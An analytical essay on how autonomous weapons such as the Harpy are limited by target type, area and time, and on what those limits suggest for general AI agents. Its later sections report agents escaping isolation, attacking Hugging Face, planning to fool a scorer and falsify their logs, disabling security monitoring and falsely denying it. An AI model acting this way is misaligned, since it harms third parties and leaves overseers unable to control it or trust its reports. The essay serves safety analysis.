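Lawyers disagree about whether people can finish checking a target before they launch a weapon that has not found it yet. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that they cannot, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon will hit, not to its class. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone decide whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

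Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. With the Harpy, the only task people complete before launch is to decide what is a lawful target, which they do by defining hostile radars as the target class. The weapon does some or all of the other three.

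The ICRC considers that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so people must finish their legal assessments by then. In the hospital case, the commander must therefore judge at ten o'clock a strike that will happen at one. On Sari's account, the check is still incomplete at ten, and proportionality depends on it because the commander cannot weigh the harm of an attack without knowing what the target is. No person is involved by the time the weapon has identified the radar. The ICRC's approach can solve this problem only if the commander can anticipate every possible strike, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on the target, area and time.

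Sari thinks the Harpy does only a modest share of the checking, because it recognises a radar by the same emission that defines the target class. This is a little generous, because a radar outside the class can emit a matching signal, as the harbour radar did in the invented emitter library.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari's survey of military manuals, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain tells its forces not to attack if there is "substantial doubt". The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.

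A seeker cannot meet any of these standards by itself, because the chance that a match is correct depends on what else is transmitting. Suppose a seeker accepts 95 percent of hostile radars and 1 percent of other radars, and all the radars transmit equally often. In an area with five hostile radars and ten others, about 98 percent of its matches will be hostile. With one hostile radar and 200 others, about 32 percent will be. The same weapon with the same library would meet Norway's standard in the first area and fail it in the second. Whoever approves the launch therefore needs to know both how the seeker performed in tests and which civilian radars are in the area.

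### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires human judgment, but not human approval of each attack, and does not list permitted targets.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's head of research joins them for the first, and its head of acquisition for the second.

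Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as those systems select equipment and not people. Weapons that only jam or otherwise disrupt equipment without physical force are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

The type of target therefore affects who has to approve a weapon, but the directive does not prohibit any type. The department could approve an autonomous weapon that attacks people if the reviewers agreed and the weapon could comply with the law of war.

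The limits on time and area are similarly flexible, because the directive does not give a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the department added area in 2023.

A new American weapon like the Harpy would need both approvals, because it attacks radars instead of defending a base or ship. It could probably meet the time limit by destroying itself when its mission ended. The department would also have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and those tests should include decoys and radar crews who change their signals.

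The deadline for updating the directive, set by the presidential memorandum of June 2026, passed in September, but the department does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2023 version. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It proposes two bans and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. In a paper written to persuade governments, the ICRC (2026) says explicitly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

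One ban would cover weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning are likely to fall into this group, especially if their behaviour can change after launch.

The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people. Attacking a soldier becomes illegal within seconds if the soldier surrenders or is seriously wounded, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

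All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within these limits:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area, and make a limited number of attacks.
- Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off, as far as this is feasible. Where it is not, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or disable itself.

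States have limited weapons by type of target before. In 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off, but not mines that a vehicle sets off. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions, so it is not exempt, even though each one looks for a vehicle. The treaty therefore limits how many sensor-guided attacks one bomb can make, as well as what it can attack.

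A Harpy would easily meet several of the ICRC's conditions because it homes on radars, uses fixed rules and can attack only once. Whether it would meet the time limit is harder to judge because the ICRC does not give a maximum number of hours.

The condition about civilians is much stricter. Even on thinly populated land, with one farmhouse per 10 square kilometres, a search area of 500 square kilometres contains 50 farmhouses. If the whole area must be free of civilians, armed forces could use a Harpy only over open sea, desert or land that everyone has left. If only the area near the radar must be free of civilians, they could use it in many more places, but they would have to know whether civilians were near a radar they had not yet found.

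Supervising early Harpys would be a problem, though the Harop, a similar weapon, can be supervised through its data link. An army would have to explain why supervision was not feasible. Jamming or a target beyond radio range might be a good reason, and would be a stronger one than saving money.

The ICRC counts tanks, armoured personnel carriers and fighter jets, as well as radars, as military by nature, so Brimstone's search for armoured vehicles would meet the target limit. The propane tanks that a Russian drone was apparently looking for in Zaporizhzhia would not qualify, and neither would ordinary trucks that an army had borrowed. The ICRC warns that a weapon looking for such trucks could easily attack similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

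The ICRC argues that objects that are military by nature are usually easier to tell apart from civilian ones. This generally holds for submarines and merchant ships, but a military radar can emit a signal very close to a civilian radar's. A treaty that only required targets to be military by nature could therefore permit a weapon with a poor library of radar signals. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would have to deal with that problem and would depend on honest testing.

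### Would other proposals allow a Harpy?

In their 2023 report, Bode and Watts recommended many of the same limits. They wanted to ban autonomous attacks on people, restrict other targets to objects that are military by nature, limit where and for how long the weapons could operate, and keep machine learning out of targeting. They also wanted to keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. They were concerned about the weapons companies were selling, and reported in a related article that 14 of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue could target people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers said a person would approve each attack.

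It is unclear whether their recommendations would allow a Harpy. They ask states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, which an autonomous Harpy cannot provide. But they also recommend keeping autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas, which would be unnecessary if these weapons were banned everywhere. They most likely mean human assessment to be the normal standard and the other limits to apply where a state departs from it.

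Article 36, a British organisation that collaborated on the report, focuses on the *target profile*, the pattern of sensor readings that causes a weapon to attack. Legal texts often use this term for the target class, but it can also describe how a weapon recognises that class. In the invented library, the class was hostile tracking radars, and the profile was three ranges of numbers. A rule about profiles would make users ask whether anything else, such as the harbour radar, could fall within those ranges. Article 36 would ban profiles that represent people and require users to understand and limit the effects of other weapons. These rules could allow a Harpy if its operators knew which radars in the search area could trigger an attack.

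JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia thinks the existing law is enough and that the United States prefers voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Russia's view has some merit, because the three tests already forbid a strike beside a hospital if the commander should have expected excessive harm, and a new list of permitted targets would not make that judgement easier. A list could also mislead a commander into thinking that an attack on a permitted target is always lawful.

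However, this position depends on states agreeing on what existing law requires. Sari and the ICRC disagree on when people must verify a target, and military manuals set different standards of certainty. Two armies could both claim to follow the law while one launched Harpys over a coast full of harbour radars and the other refused to. A treaty could settle some of those differences in advance.

| Proposal | Permitted targets | Limits on place and time | Would it allow a Harpy? |
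|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Any lawful target | Must match the commander's intentions | Yes, after two senior reviews |
| ICRC | Objects military by nature | Limited time and area, no civilians present | Over sea, desert or empty land |
| Bode and Watts | Objects military by nature | Limited time and area, no populated areas | Unclear |
| Article 36 | Objects, not people | Enough to keep the effects under control | Yes, if its users know what could set it off |
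| Existing law only | Any lawful target | Whatever the three tests require | Yes, if each attack passes the tests |

### The UN talks

Governments have mainly discussed these rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. The convention's group of governmental experts had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".

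The group's draft of December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The draft of July 2026 dropped this limit, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft still banned weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, and it required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable selection of targets. In August the ICRC proposed wording to restore the target limit and add a ban on weapons that attack people, but it supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations even without these changes.

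A Harpy could have satisfied either draft, so removing the target limit made little difference to weapons that attack radars. It mattered more for weapons that search for trucks, fuel tanks or buildings. Under the July draft, a state could use such a weapon if it could show that the effects were predictable and lawful.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that on 25 August the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed their joint 2023 call for new rules by 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half of its members. In September the experts adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down.

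The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal weakened over the last two days. Early in the week, a majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

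The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The experts can still discuss limiting weapons by type of target, but their mandate no longer commits them to include any restrictions. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

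Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. JURIST describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no single government can block a resolution, adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution affirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons and arranged further consultations, but it does not bind states or restrict what the weapons may attack.

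Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, a year after agreeing weaker restrictions within it. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. Israel, which makes the Harpy, and China, India and South Korea, which bought it, have not joined the 1997 mine ban.

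## What limits on target type suggest for general AI agents

Armed forces let the Harpy choose which radar to attack partly because it could do little else. A general AI agent plans and acts across many kinds of task, such as writing software, searching the web and sending email. If commanders can trust a weapon to act alone because its task is narrow, perhaps companies can trust a general agent to act alone as long as its task is narrow.

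Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Work describes how the United States restricts its autonomous weapons by the target classes in their libraries and by the area and duration of the search, but does not extend the argument to general AI agents. The comparison is therefore an inference from separate literatures on weapons and AI safety.

### Limits on aims and limits on means

A system can be limited in what it aims at or in what it can do, and the Harpy is limited in both. Its emitter library determines which radars it attacks. Its fuel, single warhead and radio receiver limit what it can do even if the library is wrong.

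A general agent with a single task has only the first kind of limit. Suppose an office asks an agent to book a meeting room and gives it access to email, a calendar and a payment card. The task is narrow, but it does not determine which of these the agent will use, or whether it will cancel somebody else's booking to free a room.

The Harpy also cannot plan around its limits. A capable planner that found no radar transmitting might send decoys to make the crews switch their radars on, as Israel did in 1982, but the Harpy's program only compares signals and steers.

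The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Capability control* restricts what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, while *motivation selection* shapes what it tries to do. Bostrom thought capability control was at best a temporary help, because a much more capable system would probably find a way past it, a problem the Harpy's designers did not face.

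### Giving a system one limited task

One of Bostrom's methods of motivation selection, domesticity, is to give a system modest goals. But a modest goal can still justify unlimited effort. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and tries to maximise its expected score. Once it has made a million, it may be 99.9 percent sure that it counted correctly. A recount that raises this to 99.99 percent increases the expected score by 0.0009. The goal has no penalty for recounting, so the system carries on, and it may build more equipment to count with.

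A designer could tell the system to stop at 95 percent. This removes the reason for endless checking, but it doesn't restrict the method, so any plan that reaches 95 percent is acceptable, including a harmful one.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people use many AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a part, another might test the design, and people would decide what to do with the results. This arrangement is closer to the Harpy, because each service has limited means as well as a limited aim.

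The usual objection to Drexler's proposal is economic. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that act for themselves will outperform systems that only advise, so customers will prefer them. A second problem is that services that can exchange messages may together do things that no single service could. The proposal therefore depends on controlling the connections between services as well as the services themselves.

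### Penalising impact

Another proposal leaves the task alone and charges the system for side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discuss objectives of roughly this form:

R′ = R − λD

R is the reward for the task. D measures how far the system's actions have moved the world from a baseline, usually what would have happened if it had done nothing. The number λ is the penalty for each unit of change.

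The invented figures below are for an agent that can finish a task by the permitted method or by breaking into another computer, which would earn slightly more.

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted method | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Break-in | 12 | 9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | −6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.1 the penalty is too small and the agent breaks in. At 0.5 and at 2 it uses the permitted method. If that method can't complete the task, the first row no longer applies. The agent then does nothing at 2, as its designers would want, but breaks in at 0.5, because 7.5 is better than 0. An engineer who had tested the agent only on tasks the permitted method could complete would have seen no difference between 0.5 and 2.

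The result also depends on how D measures change. If it counts physical changes or altered files, stealing a password would register as almost no change. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) instead measured how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Stealing a password would then count as a large change, because it greatly increases what the agent can do later. However, the agent has to estimate its ability to reach each goal, and researchers have tested the method mostly in small simulated worlds and games.

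The choice of baseline can also cause problems. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken. A simple penalty for departing from that outcome therefore gives the robot a reason to collect the reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of with having done nothing since the start.

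### Choosing from ordinary actions

A system that always picks the highest-scoring action will pick a harmful one whenever the score wrongly ranks it highest. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a milder rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take. The system ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each action is, and picks one of those at random.

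This rule has a guarantee. If an ordinary actor takes action *a* with probability γ(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of ordinary actions) / q

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a break-in that does 1 unit of harm, and the others do none. Picking a plan at random then has an expected harm of 0.001. If q is 0.1, the system picks at random from the 100 best plans. Even if the break-in scores highest, the system picks it only once in 100 times, whereas a system that simply maximised the score would pick it every time. The expected harm is therefore 0.01 with q at 0.1, and 1 for the maximiser.

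The guarantee holds even for harms nobody anticipated and for impossible tasks, but it does not ensure that ordinary actions are safe. If the distribution comes from an AI model that breaks in on 5 percent of its attempts, the same formula allows break-ins on up to 50 percent.

The guarantee also weakens quickly over long tasks. If the system applies the rule separately at each step, every step can multiply the expected harm by another 1/q. With q at 0.1, three steps can multiply it by 1,000, from 0.001 to 1, so in this example the formula no longer rules anything out. Applying the rule once, to whole plans, keeps the factor at ten, but complete plans are hard to list and rank for a task that takes days, when the result of each step affects what to do next.

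Using many agents creates a similar problem. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 percent. This may be tolerable if each break-in does limited harm, but it is much worse if the first agent to get through can let in the others.

### Work since 2025

Developers already use a method related to the quantilizer. When they train a language model to earn rewards, they often penalise it for drifting too far from an earlier version that only predicted text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that a good predictor must give some probability to strange behaviour in situations it has not met before. A capable agent could therefore steer towards unfamiliar situations, where the penalty for strange behaviour is small. They found some evidence for this when they trained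 a language model, but thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the full effect.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) recommends measuring an agent's drift by the situations it brings about instead of by its individual choices. This worked better in simulations of problems such as traffic control and insulin dosing. It partly addresses the same weakness, but it still needs a reference agent whose behaviour is acceptable.

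Of these proposals, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving an agent the Harpy's inability to scheme, because it removes part of the agent's reason to plan ahead. The method rewards a model for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, but never for what happens later. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that it could pass afterwards, and the new method largely prevented this. However, a model trained this way cannot learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises the strategy's value in advance.

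Commercial development has mostly gone the other way, towards agents that keep trying for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that persistence gives a model more chances to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal use of one such model after failures that its existing tests had missed. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the model's training to persist led it to carry on past the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. OpenAI added tests based on these failures, monitored whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

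### Agents with a narrow task and a forbidden shortcut

The best-documented test of the inference happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had the narrow task of breaking into one test program through one specified flaw, and was told clearly that other methods would count as failure. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

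METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the task.

The evaluation's developers estimate that the specified flaw was useless in 30 to 40 percent of the test programs, so many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Like the invented agent whose permitted method has disappeared, these agents could get a passing score only by breaking the rules.

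Having a narrow aim did not limit what the agents did. They were still trying to pass the evaluation, and nearly all of them seem to have joined the attack hoping to learn how the evaluation was scored. METR found this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method, so they looked for ways to fool it, and some worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The rule about methods failed to restrict the agents, and because they expected it to be enforced, they also planned how to avoid being caught.

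The agents understood the rule. Their written reasoning often described the attack as outside their task, and some of them questioned whether it was ethical. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Doubts rarely changed what an agent did, but one agent refused to take part. Another asked the group whether to email an outside researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

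The time limits on individual agents also failed to limit the group. Unlike a Harpy running out of fuel, an agent running out of time could leave its notes for others. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left. Some agents with little time left or no hope of passing legitimately volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might help the rest.

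The incident is not a fair sample of how agents behave. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on a public model, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off for the evaluation. METR thought those filters would probably have stopped many of the actions, which is an argument for limits on means. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6 percent used the message board, but that doesn't show that the others chose not to join in. Many may never have found the board or may have had tasks they could complete.

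The evidence also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the models involved in the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Even so, the main finding is well supported, because it rests on tens of thousands of messages that the agents under investigation wrote to one another.

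### Instructions that covered too much

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases that looked much more ordinary. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents were doing routine programming work inside the company. On 3 October one switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Somebody had told it earlier not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it applied this instruction to the alerts as well. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's safety monitor so that the result would match an example it was copying. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

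The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and concluded that their instructions allowed them to weaken it. This resembles a seeker attacking a harbour radar because the ranges in its library are too wide. An engineer can narrow those ranges and test the library again with the same signal. An instruction in English has no such ranges, and its writer cannot list everything a reader might think it covers. Someone who writes "Do not send messages", for example, may not have considered whether an alarm counts as a message.

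OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. That description fits the agent's false denial least well. The agent may have been mistaken about what it had done, or it may have been trying to hide it, and the published accounts do not show which. Either way, people cannot rely on an agent's own report to tell whether it stayed within its limits.

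METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores incidents partly by *overreach*, or how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. The July attack scores high. The October cases are harder to score because the agents went beyond what their users intended but apparently thought they had permission. Training an agent to respect boundaries might have prevented the attack, but it would not necessarily help an agent that has misjudged where a boundary is.

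### Failing a task before breaking a rule

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts in a Reuters interview (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft also asked for comments on the draft (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*).

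The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around a rule. A Harpy already behaves like this, since it destroys itself if it finds no listed radar. An agent that followed Microsoft's rule in the July evaluation would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped.

Such an agent would also have scored lower. If 35 percent of the tasks are impossible, an honest agent can pass at most 65 percent, while one that cheats successfully could pass them all. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model will pick the one that cheats. The rule can therefore work only if developers reward an honest failure, or at least do not punish it, and remove impossible tasks from training when they find them.

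The rule would help less with the October cases. An agent that put obedience first might still switch off the alerts, thinking it was obeying an instruction not to send messages. Ranking human control above other instructions should help, as long as the agent recognises that an alert to the security team is part of human control. A stricter version that forbids any change to monitoring without a person's explicit approval would have covered both October cases, but somebody has to anticipate each subject that needs such a rule.

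The code is also still a draft, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it was published. Even a final version would limit a model's behaviour only if training had made the model follow it, while the Harpy's fuel limit works whatever the software does.

### Which of the Harpy's limits carry over

All of the Harpy's five limits except its fixed rules have rough equivalents for a general agent. These equivalents are more fragile because the agent may look for a way past them.

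| Limit on the Harpy | Nearest limit on a general agent | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One target class | A list of permitted actions | Leaving the agent to interpret the list |
| One search area | Access to named computers and files only | A gap in the isolation |
| One flight | A fixed budget of time and computing | Passing work to another agent |
| One attack | A cap on payments, deletions and other lasting actions | Many agents with a cap each |
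| Fixed rules | None | |

When people call a task narrow, they usually have in mind a limit like the one on target class. For general AI agents, such a limit works badly if it is only an instruction. The agents in the July evaluation had a precise instruction and ignored it. The limit works much better if separate software, which the agent cannot change, checks every action against a list of permitted actions. Software that accepts only requests to read a calendar or book a room will not cancel anyone's booking, whatever the agent intends.

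The limits on area, time and number of actions also carry over to general AI agents if something outside the agent enforces them. Enforcing them doesn't require knowing what the agent is trying to do. For example, a bank can limit an agent's spending from an account to $100 by refusing any payment that would take the total above that. But 1,200 agents with separate accounts could together spend $120,000, so a company that runs many agents also needs a cap for the whole group.

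The Harpy does not plan, which is partly why its other limits are reliable. It never looks for a gap in the boundary of its search area or a second source of fuel, so engineers can test each limit separately, using the signals and faults they expect. General AI agents do plan, so engineers also have to consider unforeseen combinations of permitted actions that could get around a limit, and an agent may find one before they do.

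Work on weapons suggests a compromise that might also suit agents: where feasible and valuable, designers can include points in a sequence of automatic actions at which a person reviews progress and decides whether to continue. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and a person reviews each for ten seconds, the review takes about 28 hours. If the person reviews only the 20 actions that would reach a new computer, spend money or change the monitoring, it takes a little over three minutes. Software outside the agent would have to pick out those 20, because the October agents did not treat approval as necessary.

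Every limit on the methods a general agent can use also removes some of the reason for using one. Companies buy these agents because they can find methods nobody specified, and an agent restricted to a short list of methods is closer to ordinary software. A narrow task is therefore a good reason to let a machine act alone when the machine's methods are narrow too. The case for letting an agent with many methods act alone has to rest mainly on what it can access and how much it can change there.
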